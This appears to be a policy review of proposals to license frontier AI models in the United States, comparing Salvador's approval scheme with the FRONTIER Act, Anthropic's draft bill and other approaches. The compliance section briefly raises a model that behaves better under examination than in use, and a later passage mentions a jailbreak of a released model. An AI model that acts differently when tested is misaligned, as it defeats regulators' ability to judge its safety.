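Developments in 2026 have made testing look harder. In November METR reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Salvador expects the FAIA to become more effective as it builds a private stock of tests, but at this rate many of its tests of ability would be too easy within a year or two.

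Standard tests can also hide large differences between models. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on its index of benchmarks. When its staff graded the two models on tasks from their own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. These tests measured ability, not safety, but Salvador's checkpoint estimates also depend on ability tests. A board that relied on benchmark scores to decide how much security a model needs could easily choose the wrong level.

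### Compliance: whether developers would obey

Even a good test is useless if the developer cheats. Salvador's main example is Volkswagen, which installed "defeat devices" in 11 million diesel vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. When regulators asked about the discrepancy, the company gave them false technical explanations. In August 2015 an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told regulators the truth, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating soon afterward.

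An AI developer could do something similar by showing the FAIA one model and releasing another, or by submitting a model that behaves better under examination than in use. It could also use an unapproved model only inside the company, where outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Salvador expects the temptation to cheat to grow as models become more valuable. He suggests identification numbers for models, like those the FDA requires for medical devices, and technical checks to confirm that the model in use is the one the FAIA examined. He admits that these methods are immature.

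Salvador worries less about unapproved training, because only a few data centers can handle a run of this size and, when he wrote, they already had to report their location and capacity to the government. That requirement came from an executive order that Trump has since revoked, so this challenge, which Salvador graded as shallow, now looks deeper. Large runs are still hard to hide because they cost so much, and cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. But a new law would probably have to restore the reporting requirement before "shallow" was the right grade again.

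Much therefore depends on employees. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" the public about risks. Salvador notes that staff may fear losing their shares in the company if they speak out. He wants federal law to prevent such retaliation and to reward people who report violations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. He says the commission awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

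The Volkswagen case only partly supports this. Regulators were already asking about the discrepancy when the employee confessed, so the confession explained a problem that measurements had revealed. The FAIA would likewise need to test the models people actually use, as well as protect whistleblowers.

Salvador's most optimistic argument is that AI developers will have a strong incentive to comply. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies behave well in front of the FDA because their profits depend on getting new drugs approved. AI developers need approvals even more often, so Salvador thinks only extraordinary circumstances would lead them to cheat. But Volkswagen cheated even though American regulators certify cars every model year. Carpenter and Ezell themselves cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26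 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. A regulator of frontier AI should also plan for extraordinary circumstances, such as a developer that might not care much about later approvals because it believes its next model would put it permanently ahead.

### Delay: whether approval would slow American AI

Critics of approval regulation often point to nuclear power, whose decline in the United States they blame on slow and expensive licensing. Salvador takes the comparison seriously, though he notes that stagnation in electricity generation may also have contributed. His main worry about delay in AI is China. He writes that no developer's lead lasts longer than a year, so even a short delay could be damaging.

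He replies that regulators get faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it approved many more of them. But review time leaves out most of the delay. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main burden of approval is the experiments a firm must run beforehand, and clinical trials can still take a decade. Experience may not be the only reason reviews got faster, because industry fees now pay for slightly more than half of the FDA's work on medical product safety. The FAIA would need similar funding to compete for staff, since only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government. Even an 11-month review would be far too slow for a company that releases a model every five months.

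A better argument is that most tests on AI models take much less time than a flight test or a clinical trial. Because the developer plans the tests during training and the FAIA checks results as they arrive, only the last part of the review would delay a release. Salvador expects small firms to cope if they receive subsidies. Few small firms would reach the threshold anyway. Investors valued even xAI, one of the newer entrants, at $24 billion in May 2024.

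The comparison with China also partly supports Salvador's proposal, because the security checks before training are meant to prevent a theft that could end the American lead at once. Whether the checks would save more time than they take depends on how likely such a theft is, which he does not estimate.

Salvador's scheme forbids using a model inside the company before approval. If developers rely on their newest model to help build the next one, every month of review would delay that work. If a few months of review were required only before public release, research would not necessarily slow, because the developer could start on its next model in the meantime. Exempting internal research would therefore avoid much of the delay, but it would also legalize the unapproved use that outsiders find hardest to detect.

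## How it compares with other ways of licensing AI

US lawmakers were already discussing AI licenses when Salvador wrote. As *Certified Safe* recounts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, also testified in favor of licensing. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan licensing framework.

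Three more proposals followed in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), under which private verifiers would check the largest developers. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory review before release. Developers currently choose whether to submit their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

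| Proposal | Coverage | Timing of approval | Who judges | Standard | Effect of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador (2024) | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Before training and before release | Federal regulator | The model meets every requirement on its list | No training, or no release |
| Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) | Developers of advanced general-purpose or high-risk AI | Company needs a license | Independent federal body | The company manages risk, testing, data and incidents properly | No license |
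| Third Way (2026) | Frontier models, defined by training and capability | Before release | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | The model is safe to release | No release, for a limited time where possible |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Mainly developers with very high revenue and AI spending | None needed | Licensed private verifiers; Secretary of Commerce | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Temporary, renewable order |
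| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Frontier developers | None needed | Private evaluators; federal court | Government must show an imminent catastrophic risk | Court blocks release or use |
| CAISI testing today | Developers that volunteer | None needed | CAISI | None required | No direct effect |

### Licensing proposals from 2023 and 2024

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for government oversight in the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and that a developer may be unable to contain them once the model is widely available. They called for safety standards, reporting duties and a way to enforce both, with licensing as one option. They also suggested subsidies so that compliance costs would not keep small firms out.

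Blumenthal and Hawley would license companies. To qualify, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and officials could audit it. It would not need a new license for each model, which would suit an industry that releases models every few months. But a company with good procedures can still train a dangerous model, so its license is weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

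Two other reports drew on the FDA. In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed applying the agency's oversight of medicines and devices to AI, so that companies would have to prove safety before the public was exposed to any risk. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute focused on the agency's legal authority. They argued that rules set in advance offer "consistency and reliability for industry players and regulators alike", and compared the present approach to a game of whack-a-mole.

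Salvador thought nobody had yet both proposed a detailed scheme and assessed whether it would work. His main contribution is the full sequence of documents from planning to deployment. Anderljung and colleagues had already discussed approval before training, but Salvador worked out what a developer would submit and what officials would check. The checkpoint estimates seem to be the most original part, because they give officials a reason to step in during training, before anyone has used the model. He recommends them for any system that oversees training.

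Salvador also thinks that even a light regime should consider requiring approval, because a developer might test more thoroughly to be sure of getting it, even if officials simply accepted the developer's own records as true. Most of the 2026 proposals do not include even this limited requirement.

### Voluntary testing and Third Way's alternative

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on June 2, 2026, left testing before release voluntary. Voluntary testing needs no new law and delays nobody, and Sexton accepts that most developers cooperate. But developers can stop cooperating at any time, and he considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing.

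Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law when it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and had alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton doubts that it would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, though he considers that model similarly capable. He argues that the White House already has a veto over releases, and that a law would make its decisions more predictable. This is probably the best new argument for approval regulation since Salvador's proposal, because it should appeal to developers too.

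Sexton would require an independent safety judgment before each model release. He compares this with how the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Cars are a poor example, since American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. He would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access to new models, and he wants any decision to block a model to be reversible where possible. Either CAISI or licensed private firms could do the vetting. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but it might be slow, and the White House could interfere with it.

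Of the 2026 proposals, Sexton's is the closest to Salvador's. It would require oversight throughout development but approval only before release, so a developer could still train a valuable model in a poorly protected data center. Sexton doesn't explain what a model would have to do to pass, a problem that Salvador's list of requirements also leaves unsolved.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, first released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have required private audits twice a year for up to three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

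The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model using the same threshold as Salvador's proposal, 10^26 operations, and also counts fine-tuning. But its strictest duties apply only to developers of such models that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Like any rule based on spending, this would miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Salvador's regulator could lower the threshold as training methods improve, but officials under the Act could only raise its thresholds, so lowering them would require a new law.

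Each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident, such as a cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The review would also cover models used only inside the company, which Salvador considers among the most dangerous cases.

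Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, likes that the bill sets one public standard without writing a particular testing method into law. Verifiers could start work before anyone had written a complete list of requirements. But they would have to weigh probabilities that Carpenter and Ezell doubt anyone can estimate, and a very useful model could pass despite a considerable risk.

A developer would not have to wait for the verifier before releasing a model. If the verifier found a serious weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have seven more to judge whether the response was adequate. The model could stay in use in the meantime. Under the bill, later regulations would specify when a developer must correct a weakness.

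A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding of imminent risk.

Pausing training would be much harder under the FRONTIER Act than under Salvador's scheme. In his example, the board pauses training of an invented model, Heron, until the data center is more secure. Under the Act, the Secretary would first have to determine, at least provisionally, that a catastrophe was imminent, and weak data center security would rarely be enough to justify that finding.

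### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a statement that the company's draft bill puts its policy framework into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as adding that the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like.

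Stanciuc reports that private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale in the FRONTIER Act. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

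A court hearing would protect developers from sudden or politically motivated orders, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after what happened to Fable 5. But a hearing would delay action in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and the developer go to court afterward. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Charlie Bullock, who had reviewed the June draft from Congress, objected that evaluators would not need licenses. He expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

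Anthropic told lawmakers that the part of the draft that overrides state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The draft is still a company's proposal, not a bill before Congress.

If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, Salvador's scheme would keep it off the market, while the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both let the developer release it.

### Liability, private regulators and rules on use

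Gabriel Weil would rely mainly on liability, which lets the companies that know the models best choose the precautions. He would make developers liable even without proof of negligence, require them to carry insurance, and allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic.

*Certified Safe* takes two of its objections to liability, the difficulty of proving negligence and the risk of bankruptcy, from Weil's own criticism of current law. Weil designed his reforms to fix these problems, so the objections are weaker against them than Salvador suggests. A better objection is that punitive damages can only work as a warning if a smaller accident comes first. Damages would also do little about a foreign state that had already stolen a model.

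Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets". Governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete to develop better methods. Sexton cites a related argument by the policy writer Dean Ball that private verifiers could improve safety without the United States losing its lead. Salvador has three objections to private regulators, and the FRONTIER Act provides a concrete design for testing those objections.

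He thinks there are too few AI developers to support a competitive market, a concern Hadfield and Clark also raise. The bill does little about this, because only the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. Regular reviews would provide steady work, but a verifier might still depend on one or two clients, who could switch to another verifier. To limit that pressure, verifiers would have to show their independence from the industry, and they could lose their licenses if models they had verified proved too risky. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only after the department had licensed one with room for new clients, so it would never begin if no suitable firm applied.

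Salvador also fears that private regulators would not share what they learned, and that their knowledge would be lost if they closed. The bill would address most of this by requiring verifiers to give the Commerce Department their methods and reports, and by letting officials demand the supporting material or order a new assessment. The government would keep learning even if individual verifiers closed, though competing verifiers might still learn little from each other.

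Salvador's remaining objection is that to repeat a developer's experiments, a regulator needs the model itself, which is too valuable to share with small private firms. The bill would give verifiers access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, and would let developers impose narrow security rules. Verifiers would not need a copy of the model if they ran their tests on the developer's own computers, which weakens the objection. But every verifier and subcontractor would add people whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit.

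Policymakers could also regulate how people use AI models rather than the models themselves. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by the time Salvador wrote. A medical regulator knows what an accurate diagnosis looks like, so it can write much more exact requirements than anyone can for a general-purpose model. Salvador replies that rules on applications would miss the theft of a model and a developer's internal use of it, and that regulators of applications lack the access they need to judge the underlying model. His reply is convincing for catastrophic risks, since someone making a biological weapon will not apply for a license, but much less so for a problem like bias in hiring, where the harm depends on how an employer uses the model.

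### Legal challenges to approval

Developers could challenge an approval law in court, and the outcome of a free speech challenge would be the hardest to predict. American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that stop people from publishing without official permission. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled against licensing rules for the export of encryption software, partly because they gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. But a developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could make a similar argument.

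The government could answer that it was regulating a dangerous product, regardless of the content of the model's output. This argument would be stronger for requirements about biological weapons than for those about misinformation or bias, which Salvador also wants in the federal code. A law limited to catastrophic harms would therefore be easier to defend.

The regulator would also need clear authorization from Congress, which the Supreme Court required in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) for agencies deciding questions of great economic and political importance. The Energy or Commerce Department probably could not create Salvador's scheme under its existing powers. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks penalties for fraud. That ruling may prevent the FAIA from fining developers by itself. The FRONTIER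 Act largely avoids this problem by having the Attorney General sue for penalties in court.

Congress can also give private bodies only limited government power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a federal subsidy program because the FCC kept the final decision. The FRONTIER Act follows that pattern by leaving emergency orders to the Secretary. Salvador thinks a law could in principle let private verifiers block releases themselves, but such a law would be easier to challenge.

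Even if the law survived, developers could contest individual decisions. A court can overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency did not give adequate reasons. Salvador's board could more easily defend a refusal based on a failed test than one based on a broad principle, but he expects early requirements to rely on broad principles. The FRONTIER Act requires written findings for final orders, gives developers a quick hearing, and keeps an order in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspends it. An approval law would need similar procedures, or a lawsuit could undo a refusal before officials had explained it.

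### Salvador's work since 2024

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood that the America First Policy Institute published on March 31, 2026, argues that the federal government lacks the staff and technical capacity to keep up with AI. *Certified Safe* had left open whether a regulator could hire enough experts. According to the brief, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while even the median software engineer in the AI industry earned more than $500,000.

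The brief asks Congress to spend $50 million on the US Tech Force, which places technical specialists in federal agencies for one or two years. A part-time reserve would let experts work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. Each agency could also hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules. Other recommendations would help agencies buy AI tools faster and give them more secure computing capacity.

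Salvador and colleagues also want Congress to give CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats a basis in law, more money and more influence over other agencies. They say the government needs the expertise of these bodies to assess AI for national security, adopt it in its own work and forecast how it will develop. They also want officials to use these forecasts to remove unnecessary regulations early, and they praise President Trump for repealing "burdensome Biden-era regulations".

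Sexton calls for a CAISI budget of at least $100 million a year, whether CAISI vets models itself or leaves that work to private verifiers. He cites the brief for this, but not *Certified Safe*.
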